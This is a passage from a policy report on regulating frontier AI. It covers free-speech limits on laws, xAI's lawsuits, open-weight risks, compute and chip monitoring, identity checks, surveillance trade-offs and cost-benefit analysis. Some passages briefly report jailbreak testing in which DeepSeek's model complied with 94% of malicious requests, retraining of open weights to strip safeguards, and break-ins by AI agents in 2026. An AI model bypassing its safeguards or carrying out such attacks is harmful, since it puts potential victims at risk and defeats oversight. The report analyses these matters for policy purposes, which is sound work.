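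*Bernstein* has less legal force than its fame suggests. The majority stressed that it was not holding that all software is speech. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its export rules before the rehearing.

The government can regulate code for what it does, even when the code is speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was speech but compared it to a skeleton key. They applied intermediate scrutiny, under which the government needs a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and may not restrict much more speech than necessary.

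Model weights look more like the skeleton key than like Bernstein's program. They are billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can read them as a programmer reads source code. But researchers learn from studying them, and people use them to produce text, which the First Amendment normally protects. No court appears to have ruled on whether it protects weights. Courts would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to a ban aimed at a model's ability to help make pathogens, but they would almost certainly strike down one aimed at the political views in its output.

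If judges treated a weights ban as a prior restraint, the nearest precedent would be *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after others published similar information. So a court may block publication when the danger is grave enough, but the order is useful only while nobody else publishes the same thing. *Bernstein* suggests that a licensing requirement for publishing weights would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it had clear criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal.

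### Three tests for forcing a company to speak

State laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to publish information, and the First Amendment limits such requirements too. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes the three tests courts use.

| Test | What the government has to show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it | The law fails |
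| *Central Hudson* (intermediate scrutiny) | A substantial interest that the law directly advances without requiring more than necessary | Uncertain |
| *Zauderer* | The disclosure is purely factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | The law survives |

The two easier tests apply only to commercial speech, such as advertising or information that helps customers compare products. Judges used to review most factual disclosures under *Zauderer*. But in 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centres, because abortion is controversial. Companies have since argued that many other subjects are controversial too.

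The Ninth Circuit's decisions since then are hard to reconcile. It let a city make shops warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. But courts have struck down cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate and for acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods, because scientists disagreed about the danger. The Ninth Circuit also blocked a California law that made online services report the risks they posed to children, although the law kept those reports confidential. Scientists also disagree about catastrophic risk from AI, so a duty to warn the public about it would be vulnerable in court.

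Sokhansanj and Arnold think judges may be making an unstated distinction between disclosures that explain how a product works and disclosures that suggest it is harmful. They advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements. This would make a safety law easier to defend, but the public may not be able to tell from the facts alone how dangerous a model is.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

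The leading AI case concerns AB 2013, a California law that took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to post a summary of their training data covering twelve topics, including who owns the data and whether it contains personal information. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to block it. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to grant a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended enforcement against xAI during the case.

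Bernal held that the law probably regulates commercial speech, because the summaries help people choose between models. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his example of a customer who wants to know whether a model learned from certain medical data. He applied the *Central Hudson* test and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, though it had "a distinct possibility" of doing so. He left open whether the summaries are useful enough to customers and whether the law requires more than necessary.

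xAI also argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation. Bernal found its description of those secrets too general but didn't reject the claim for good. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without apparent difficulty. That makes it harder for xAI to claim that compliance would ruin a developer, unless its data differ from theirs in some way that deserves protection.

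On appeal, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit for strict scrutiny, and California asked for a more lenient test than Bernal's. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reported in July that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, filed a brief in favour of transparency, arguing that disclosure lets people make informed decisions "as both consumers and citizens" (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)). Both a company's wish not to speak and the public's wish for information are free-speech interests.

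The judges appeared sceptical of xAI at the hearing on 18 November, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). Ten days later they had not published a decision (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

### Would the frontier laws survive?

No company appears to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 by early December 2026. The closest guide to how such a suit might go is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a Ninth Circuit ruling of 9 November on two California climate laws.

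The Ninth Circuit let California make large companies report greenhouse gases from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It held that requiring them to report the emissions of their suppliers and customers, or to publish an assessment of the financial risks they face from climate change, probably violates the First Amendment. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the judges regarded emissions figures as facts, but saw the risk assessments as predictions and value judgements on a politically contested subject.

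The table matches duties on AI developers with the nearest precedent. None of these rulings concerned frontier AI, so the predictions are uncertain.

| Duty | Nearest precedent | Likely test | Main legal weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a safety incident to the state | A company's own emissions | Intermediate | The developer may have to judge whether the incident raised catastrophic risk |
| Publish existing safety procedures | Social media companies' existing moderation policies | Intermediate | The state also chooses the subjects that the procedures must cover |
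| Publish an assessment of catastrophic risk | Climate-risk reports | Strict | It requires predictions on a contested subject |
| Keep dangerous weights unpublished | *Corley* and *Bernstein* | Intermediate, or stricter if judges see a prior restraint | Less restrictive safeguards may be available |

SB 53's safety frameworks fall somewhere between the second and third rows. California could argue that a framework describes the developer's own product and that the developer chooses most of its contents. A challenger could reply that deciding which abilities count as catastrophic is as much a prediction as anything in a climate-risk report. The challenger could add that many developers published frameworks before any law required it, which matters because the court in the climate case treated encouraging voluntary disclosure as a less restrictive alternative to requiring it.

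The ruling is preliminary, and the panel was divided. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports that Judge Bennett would have blocked all the emissions reports, because he doesn't think information becomes commercial speech just because investors might find it useful. If a larger panel or the Supreme Court agreed with him, even requirements to report facts about AI would be harder to defend.

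*Sanchez* could also push states towards heavier regulation. The judges suggested that California could limit emissions directly instead of making companies write about climate risk. The equivalent for AI would be to require particular tests or security measures. Such rules mainly regulate conduct, so they may be easier to defend under the First Amendment, but they would leave developers less freedom than a duty to publish a framework that they largely design themselves.

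### Is building a model an "expressive act"?

xAI made an argument that would threaten direct regulation as well when it sued Colorado in April 2026. The state's AI Act would have obliged developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports xAI's claim that developing a model is an "expressive act" and that the law would force it to change its training data to suit the state's views.

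If courts accepted that claim in full, a duty to remove a model's knowledge of biological weapons could also count as a restriction on speech. A narrower version seems more plausible, under which a state could not dictate a model's opinions on race or politics but could limit its ability to cause physical harm. The unsigned tracker *AI State Legislation* (2026) says the Justice Department joined the suit and a court order froze enforcement. Colorado has since replaced the act with a narrower law, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026), so the court in that case may never rule on the claim.

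California regulated AI content more directly with two laws on election deepfakes. AB 2839 banned people from distributing certain deceptive AI-made material about elections, and AB 2655 required large platforms to block or label it. In August 2025, federal judge John Mendez struck down AB 2839 under the First Amendment because it targeted political speech based on its content and the state had less restrictive options.

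He blocked AB 2655 for a different reason, which was that it conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. He did not decide whether the First Amendment would also forbid such a duty. California has appealed, and the case was still pending in March 2026, according to the challengers' law firm (Cahill (2026)). These rulings are a poor guide to rules on biological or cyber risk, because a fake video of a candidate does harm by persuading people, while a cyberattack can do harm without persuading anyone.

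### What people gain from open weights

Publishing a model's weights gives researchers access that a company's website doesn't. They can examine how the model computes its answers, retrain it, and repeat an experiment years later on the same version. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patient records to an outside company. A small firm can adapt it without the developer's permission, although it still has to pay for hardware. Users can also keep running the model if the developer withdraws it.

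A ban on open weights would also make some dangers harder to study, unless developers gave outside researchers secure access. For example, researchers need a model they can retrain to find out whether retraining removes its safeguards.

The same access means that a developer can't undo a mistake. A developer that hosts a model can correct a fault or block a user, but people with their own copies can ignore updates and retrain the model to answer requests it used to refuse. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes its weights. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. A model that complies may still lack the ability to do serious harm.

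### How much risk do open models add?

Defenders of open models argue that governments should look at marginal risk, the danger a new model adds beyond what people can already do with other models, search engines and textbooks. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tried to measure this risk before the company published its gpt-oss models. They retrained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" danger level. It increased biological capability only slightly compared with other open models.

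That result supports the decision to publish gpt-oss, but the researchers worked for the company that wanted to publish it. Comparing a new model with existing ones also has a weakness, because every release raises the baseline for the next. If each of ten new models made a dangerous task only 10% easier than the one before, the tenth would make it about 2.6 times as easy as at the start, even though each release had seemed harmless by comparison. A regulator therefore needs a fixed limit on dangerous abilities as well as a comparison with existing models.

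The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by more than 30 governments, estimated that the leading open models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A dangerous ability may therefore appear in a closed model some months before it appears in one that anyone can download. Governments could use that time to improve defences, for example by screening orders of synthetic DNA, but only if someone tests the closed models and shares the results.

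Developers may be able to publish a model without some of its dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts useful for making biological weapons from the training data of several small models, with little loss of other abilities. The models still largely lacked this knowledge after the researchers retrained them on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text. They could still use dangerous information that someone put into the prompt, and filtering might work less well for hacking, where useful and harmful skills overlap more. But if filtering works on large models, courts would have a reason to reject a blanket ban on publishing them, because the state could require filtering instead.

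Government reviews have mostly advised against restrictions for now. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence didn't justify restricting open weights, though it didn't rule out restrictions later. It recommended collecting evidence, setting thresholds for concern and preparing to act if models crossed them. The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) went further and encouraged open models, partly to spread American technology abroad. Both predate the break-ins by AI agents in 2026. The break-ins show that agents can carry out real attacks, but they are little evidence of how dangerous it is to publish weights, because those agents ran on their developers' own systems.

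### The right to compute

Some states protect computing itself, whether or not it counts as speech. Montana passed the first "right to compute" law in April 2025. The law allows the state to restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing only when doing so is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest" (quoted in the Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states*, 2026). This test is close to strict scrutiny, and it would apply to limits on how much compute someone may use as well as to limits on speech.

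The Montana law lists interests that can justify a restriction, including preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and dealing with nuisances caused by data centres. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank that supports such laws, says the law's safety provisions include a mechanism for returning an AI system to human control and an annual review of risks. Similar bills were moving forward in Ohio, New Hampshire and South Carolina in March 2026.

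Suppose Montana wanted to license every training run above a compute threshold. Preventing mass death would surely count as a compelling interest. The state would have more trouble showing that the licence was narrowly tailored, because the threshold would also cover large models that pose no danger. A duty to test models above the threshold for specific abilities would be easier to defend.

Montana's right-to-compute law gives developers less protection than the First Amendment does. The state legislature can amend it or override it with a later law, and it doesn't bind Congress. It matters more as a limit on state agencies and local councils. Some New Hampshire legislators want to put a right to compute in their state's constitution, which would also bind future legislatures.

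### How Europe weighs the same freedoms

European courts rely less on categories of speech. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects expression, scientific research and the freedom to run a business. Under a test called proportionality, a law may limit these rights if it pursues a legitimate aim, helps to achieve it, goes no further than necessary and doesn't impose a burden out of proportion to the benefit. In 2016, the EU's highest court used this test to uphold a ban on certain statements on cigarette packets, even true ones, because of the danger to health.

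A European judge could therefore accept that a safety framework contains predictions and still uphold the duty to publish it, if the burden was small and the danger serious. This gives legislators more room than the American tests do, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on how the judge weighs an uncertain catastrophe.

The AI Act includes some of these compromises. It exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, and it requires less documentation from publishers of open-source models unless a model poses systemic risk. The Commission can order a company to withdraw or recall a dangerous general-purpose model.

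## How much monitoring of people would enforcement need?

Every rule needs some way of checking compliance. For example, someone has to find out that a model is dangerous before the Commission can order a company to withdraw it. These checks affect very different numbers of people. Officials only have to read a document to enforce a duty to publish it, but enforcing a ban on asking a chatbot certain questions requires someone to monitor what users type.

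| Rule | What officials have to observe | Who comes under observation |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | The document | Nobody |
| Follow the framework and report incidents | Internal records and what staff tell them | A few developers |
| Report every training run above a certain size | Who uses large numbers of chips, and for how long | Cloud companies and their biggest customers |
| Never train above a certain size | The same, without gaps | Every owner of a large data centre |
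| Keep a model's weights off the internet | Websites and file transfers | Developers, hosting sites and eventually anyone with a copy |
| Keep certain people or requests away from a model | Users' identities or messages | Every user |

Enforcing a cap on training takes the same kind of information as enforcing a reporting duty, but it allows fewer mistakes. If officials miss one run above the cap, somebody has a model that the cap was meant to prevent, whereas a missed report leaves them knowing less about one developer.

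### Why the number of people grows

Monitoring the training of frontier models affects few people for now, because it takes tens of thousands of specialised chips to train one, and only a small number of companies own that many or can afford to rent them. The information collected is mostly about how companies use machines rather than anyone's private life.

The amount of monitoring needed changes as the same ability becomes cheaper to produce. Pilz, Heim and Brown call this the access effect in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). In their example, training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year. Better chips and algorithms both contributed.

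Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability now takes 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for three months, and that the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year. For the cost column, suppose also that an H100 rents for $2 an hour today and that the price of computing halves every two years, roughly the past trend for AI chips.

| Years from now | H100 chips needed for three months | Cost of the run | Hardware that officials have to watch |
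|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | $130 million | Large data centres built for AI |
| 1 | 10,000 | $31 million | Also the clusters that smaller cloud companies rent out |
| 3 | 1,100 | $1.7 million | Also clusters at research institutes and ordinary large companies |
| 5 | 120 | $94,000 | Also any room with 15 servers of eight chips each |

After ten years at this rate, a single H100 chip could complete the training run in about six weeks, and officials would have to watch everyone who owned one. Nobody knows whether the trend could last that long. If the compute needed fell by only half each year, the run would still take about 940 chips after five years. But a slower trend only postpones the problem, and people who can download a model's weights don't have to train it.

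The largest developers benefit from cheaper training too, so Pilz and colleagues expect them to reach new dangerous abilities first. Overseeing those developers can therefore address the most severe risks "at least for a time". Their strongest models could meanwhile help with defence, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This is less promising in fields where attack is much easier than defence, which may include biotechnology. In such fields, a government might eventually have to choose between monitoring many more people and accepting the risk.

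### What cloud companies can see

Many AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use these companies as intermediaries, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. A cloud company would check the identity of its largest customers, record how much compute they use and refuse service to those who break the rules. Developers with their own data centres would have the same duties, so that they could not avoid them by classifying the work as internal.

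Cloud companies already collect much of this information to bill customers and manage their machines. Heim and colleagues think it is probably enough to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one for users, and to estimate the compute involved. That would also help inspectors verify an international pause. But their assessment dates from 2024 and covers the main phase of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Developers now also train models by letting them practise tasks, which looks more like ordinary use and may be harder to detect.

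Cloud companies can also use customer records to check what developers tell the government. Suppose a developer must report any training run above a certain size, and it claims to have trained several small models instead of one large one. The cloud company can compare that claim with the developer's usage and flag a mismatch. A developer might still split a run between two cloud companies, so someone has to combine the two companies' reports.

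Cloud companies can't see what data a model was trained on, or whether the developer ran a required safety test, unless they look at the customer's code and data. Confidential computing might make that unnecessary. The developer runs the test in a sealed part of the chip that even the machine's owner can't read, and the chip produces a signed statement of which program ran. A regulator could then confirm, without seeing the model, that the test took place. Heim and colleagues say the technique needs more research before cloud companies can offer it for such checks. It also wouldn't show whether the test was good, or reveal a second model on chips that the developer never declared.

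### The American chip rules of November 2026

The newest American rules use similar checks, but their purpose is to keep computing power from China and other rivals. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give Chinese companies remote access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 H100 chips.

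Exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre won't answer, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies can avoid that requirement if monthly reports list the parties, products and quantities.

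This rule sorts customers by nationality and gives officials little information about what anyone trains. It would cover a Chinese company that rented 1,000 chips to forecast the weather but not an American company training the dangerous model in the example. The limit also applies to the amount of hardware rather than to total compute. In a little over three years, the three-month run in the example would need fewer than 750 chips, or in about two years if the developer spread the training over a year.

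Congress may add a second kind of check through the Chip Security Act, which would direct the government to require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The version that a House committee passed in March would also require chipmakers to report credible information about diverted chips (Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*).

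The best-known method of location verification measures how long a chip takes to reply. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a server at a known location that sends a signal to the chip, which answers with proof of its identity. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within five milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server and can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy.

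Nvidia and other companies once argued that tracking might not be feasible. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require newer cloud companies outside the United States to install its tracking software, which already covers more than 100,000 chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company also plans physical inspections. Location checks are among the least intrusive tools because they need only reveal where each chip is. They can't show that someone in China is remotely using a chip in Malaysia, so they don't replace customer checks.

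### Checking the identity of users

Rules about who may use a model affect far more people than rules about data centres. The proposed GUARD Act would need identity checks to keep minors away from AI companions, chatbots that simulate friendship or romance. The Act is meant to protect children rather than prevent a catastrophe, but a safety rule that let only some people ask about dangerous subjects would need similar checks.

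The original bill would have made chatbot companies freeze every account until its user proved their age, such as with a government document or biometric data (Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that companies could then link every conversation to a verified person. Activists, abuse survivors and others who avoid showing identification would lose access. Stored documents also attract hackers. One firm that checks identities for TikTok, Uber and X left personal information exposed for more than a year, according to Reason.

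Lawmakers later narrowed the bill to AI companions, which removes much of the burden from ordinary chatbot users. EFF still opposes it because adults would have to prove their age with something tied to their real identity, such as financial records or an age-verified app store account. EFF also expects small developers to block younger users, because the definitions are vague and the maximum fine has risen from $100,000 to $250,000 per violation.

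An age check's design determines how much information it exposes. California is trying to make age checks on the user's device the standard (Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*). If a phone sends a chatbot company only confirmation that its owner is over 18, the company doesn't have to learn her name, although the phone's maker may know it.

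Developers can also limit a powerful model to approved organisations. GovAI lists GPT 5.5 Cyber, GPT Rosalind and Claude Mythos as models that companies released only to selected users. Such programmes require identity checks on perhaps hundreds of organisations instead of hundreds of millions of people. The drawback is that other organisations are excluded, so if a model finds software flaws, a large bank on the approved list can repair its systems while a small hospital has to wait. The developer chooses who gets this advantage, and a government can take it away, as when American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos from approved users.

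### Bostrom's argument for watching everyone

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) considers what would happen if almost anyone could cause mass destruction. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons could have been one if they had been easy to make. They need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but Bostrom imagines a world in which a student could build a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks secrecy and research bans would soon fail there, and many cities would be destroyed.

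According to Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

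Bostrom concludes that a general defence against such inventions would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", in some cases set up before the invention exists. His conclusion is conditional on the vulnerable world hypothesis, and he regards it as an open question whether that hypothesis is true. A comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* quotes his view that this reason for surveillance has a strength "roughly proportional to the probability" that the hypothesis is true.

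The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), objects that Bostrom looks harder for new benefits of stronger government than for new dangers from it. Hanson also worries that rules designed for extreme cases turn out badly, and he has seen no data showing that small groups can do more damage than they used to. The lack of such data is less reassuring about AI than about guns and bombs, because the most destructive weapons have needed large teams of experts, and an AI that could replace those experts might let a small group build them.

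*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because even one person in 100 million would be about 80 people worldwide. The essay also questions whether technological development has to continue. A society could choose not to develop a technology that would by default destroy civilization, but it would have to make sure nobody else did, which requires monitoring.

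Mass surveillance also works poorly for detecting rare events. Suppose a system monitors a billion AI users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. If it detects 99% of the attackers and wrongly flags only one in 1,000 innocent users, it would flag 99 attackers and about a million innocent people. Investigators would have to clear about 10,000 people for every attacker they found.

Narrower monitoring is an option for many dangers. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make synthetic DNA for everyone, instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine. Someone who used AI to design a pathogen would then still have to order the DNA, and screening those orders would affect far fewer people than reading everyone's conversations with chatbots.

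### Two fears about power

Opponents of oversight fear that it would give governments and large companies new control over everyone else. The cloud proposal raises this concern because some cloud companies would have a legal duty to monitor customers they compete with. Google, for example, sells computing power to Anthropic and also builds rival models, so the duty would give it an official reason to study a competitor's training runs. Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition because the rules would cover few customers, but those few include the cloud companies' main rivals in AI.

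Officials can also use their discretion in ways that outsiders can't check. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report on Megaspeed, a data centre company and major Nvidia customer that Commerce Department agents were investigating for suspected chip smuggling. Months into the investigation, Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, and the case moved to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Without independent review, the public can't tell whether that is true, or whether a company with fewer connections would have received the same treatment.

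Many supporters of regulation fear that AI will create this kind of control even without a safety law. Surveillance used to require people to read what it collected. A government that intercepted 10,000 words a day from each of a million people would need about 83,000 staff reading eight hours a day. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, an AI model could read all of it for about $1,300 a day. AI might also replace some of the soldiers, police and clerks whose refusal to obey has sometimes stopped a ruler. A company with a long lead in AI could gain similar power over people who never voted for it. On Pettit's account of freedom, they would be less free even if the company never used that power.

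Together, the two fears give more reason to monitor a few large training runs than to monitor users. Overseeing the largest runs makes it harder for a company or an agency to build an extremely powerful system in secret. Reading every user's messages would require the surveillance tools that worry the second group, and a later government could use those tools for other purposes.

### Warrants, data limits and independent review

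Heim and colleagues want cloud companies to keep detailed records private in most cases and hand them over only in response to a warrant or other legal demand. Regulators would normally see totals, such as how much compute a customer had used, and would receive automatic reports only about cases such as very large training runs. Customers below a set level of use would be exempt. Spot checks could replace constant monitoring for less risky work.

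A warrant protects customers only if a judge can refuse it, and a customer who loses access to computing needs a way to appeal. To limit cloud companies' conflict of interest, the law could bar them from sharing monitoring data with their own AI teams, and an outside auditor could check compliance. Congress can also review how agencies use their powers. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats plan to examine federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools after they take control in January 2027.

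These limits protect most people only while the chip-use threshold for monitoring stays high. In the worked example, officials would have to lower it from 30,000 chips to 120 within five years to keep monitoring the same AI capability. A law could require the legislature to vote on each reduction, so that an agency couldn't extend monitoring to thousands of ordinary organisations on its own.

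## How have governments weighed the costs against the risk?

American agencies have a standard method for judging whether a rule is worth its cost, but it has played almost no part in decisions about frontier AI. California's governor vetoed one safety bill and signed a milder one, the EU postponed part of its AI Act, and President Trump ordered his officials to fight state AI laws. None of these governments appears to have published an estimate of how much its decision would change the chance of a catastrophe, or to have compared that change with the cost.

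### The official method

Federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major rules since 1993, according to Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough*. The White House budget office oversees the process and issues instructions known as Circular A-4. The Biden administration rewrote them in 2023, and the Trump administration brought back the 2003 version in early 2025, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* recounts. Under either version, an agency puts a dollar value on as many of a rule's effects as it can, then compares the costs with the benefits.

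Agencies convert deaths into dollars using the value of a statistical life, which reflects what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, stresses that this isn't what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

Current official values of a statistical life are higher than the $10 million Jones uses. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the health department's central figure as $14.1 million, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the Department of Transportation keeps up to date, gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

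The method works well for rules such as a new standard for car brakes. Suppose the standard costs $1 billion a year and engineers expect it to prevent 100 deaths. If each death prevented is valued at $14.1 million, the benefit is $1.41 billion, and regulators can later check the engineers' estimate against crash records. There are no such records for AI catastrophes, so regulators have no figure for the benefit.

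The 2003 circular suggests break-even analysis for such cases. The agency works out how large the unknown benefit would have to be to equal the cost, then asks whether a benefit of that size is plausible. The Department of Homeland Security has used this approach for counterterrorism rules, whose benefits are also hard to estimate.

### A break-even calculation for an AI rule

Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would kill a million people. At $13 million per death, close to the transport department's value for 2023, the catastrophe would cost $13 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly probability of the catastrophe by at least 1 in 13,000 ($1 billion divided by $13 trillion), which means about 77 fewer expected deaths a year.

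With the health department's range of values, the hurdle lies between 1 in 6,600 and 1 in 21,500. That uncertainty is small compared with the uncertainty about the risk itself and about the rule's effect. The table shows what share of the risk the rule would have to remove if it is certain to have an effect, and if it has only a one in four chance of having one.

| Yearly chance of the catastrophe without the rule | Share of the risk to remove if the rule surely works | Share to remove if it has a one in four chance of working |
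|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.8% | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 31% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 77% | Can't break even |
| 1 in 20,000 | Can't break even | Can't break even |

A rule can easily cut the yearly risk by 1 in 13,000 if that risk is 1 in 100. If the risk is 1 in 10,000, the rule has to remove most of it, which few people would expect a published document to do. An official who says the rule "only" has to achieve this cut therefore makes the test sound easy when it may not be. The single number also leaves out the possibility that the rule increases the danger, for example by letting a less careful foreign developer take the lead.

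The calculation should also count deaths caused by delay. If the rule slowed medical research enough to cause 77 extra deaths a year, its cost would double to $2 billion. If it caused 500, the cost would be $7.5 billion, and the reduction in the probability of disaster needed to justify the rule would rise to about 1 in 1,700. So a safety rule can fail this test even when a million lives are at stake.

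Lost freedom is harder to include. The $1 billion would cover lawyers, auditors and lost sales, but probably not the loss to a researcher who is forbidden to publish her model. An agency can still calculate how large that loss would have to be to outweigh the rule's net benefit. A rule that cut the yearly risk by 1 in 5,000 would be worth $2.6 billion, which is $1.6 billion more than it costs, or about $4.70 per American. Someone who values the lost freedom at more than that per person, on average, should oppose the rule. People who consider free publication a right will reject this comparison, and so will some of their opponents, who believe people have a right not to be killed by somebody else's experiment.

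The 1993 order requires benefits to "justify" costs, not to exceed them in dollars, so officials may count effects like these even when they have no price. In practice, effects without a price can easily drop out of the analysis. In January 2026 the EPA announced that it would stop putting a dollar value on certain health effects of ozone and fine particles because the estimates were uncertain. According to The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026), this in effect gave them no monetary value in the agency's analysis. The air pollution estimates rest on decades of medical data. If they are too uncertain to count, any estimate for AI catastrophe would be too, and every rule to prevent one would appear to have costs but no benefits.

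Executive Order 14192, which Trump signed in January 2025, also favours effects with an invoice. It tells agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and it limits the total cost of new rules whatever their benefits. (There is an exemption for national security, which might cover some AI rules.)

These instructions apply to federal agencies. They don't bind state legislatures, Congress, or a president who issues an order, and nearly every American decision on frontier AI so far has come from one of those three.

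### California's veto and the law that followed

SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill required developers to write a safety protocol and make sure they could shut the model down before they began training it, and then to take "reasonable care" to prevent mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. Wiener removed a proposed new state regulator and the threat of perjury charges after companies objected, and the bill passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9.

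Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security" while holding back useful innovation. He also noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. That figure gives some idea of what the state could lose, but it isn't an estimate of what the bill would have cost.

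His point about settings applies well to hiring software, which does harm only when an employer relies on it. It applies less well to weapons, because the attacker, not the developer, chooses the setting. His point about small models has held up better, since a given ability takes less computing power every year.

Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. Their June 2025 report favoured public disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and outside evaluation. SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, follows the first three recommendations much more closely than the fourth.

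| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for companies above $500 million in revenue |
| Duty to prevent catastrophic harm | Reasonable care | None, beyond following the company's own framework |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Dropped |
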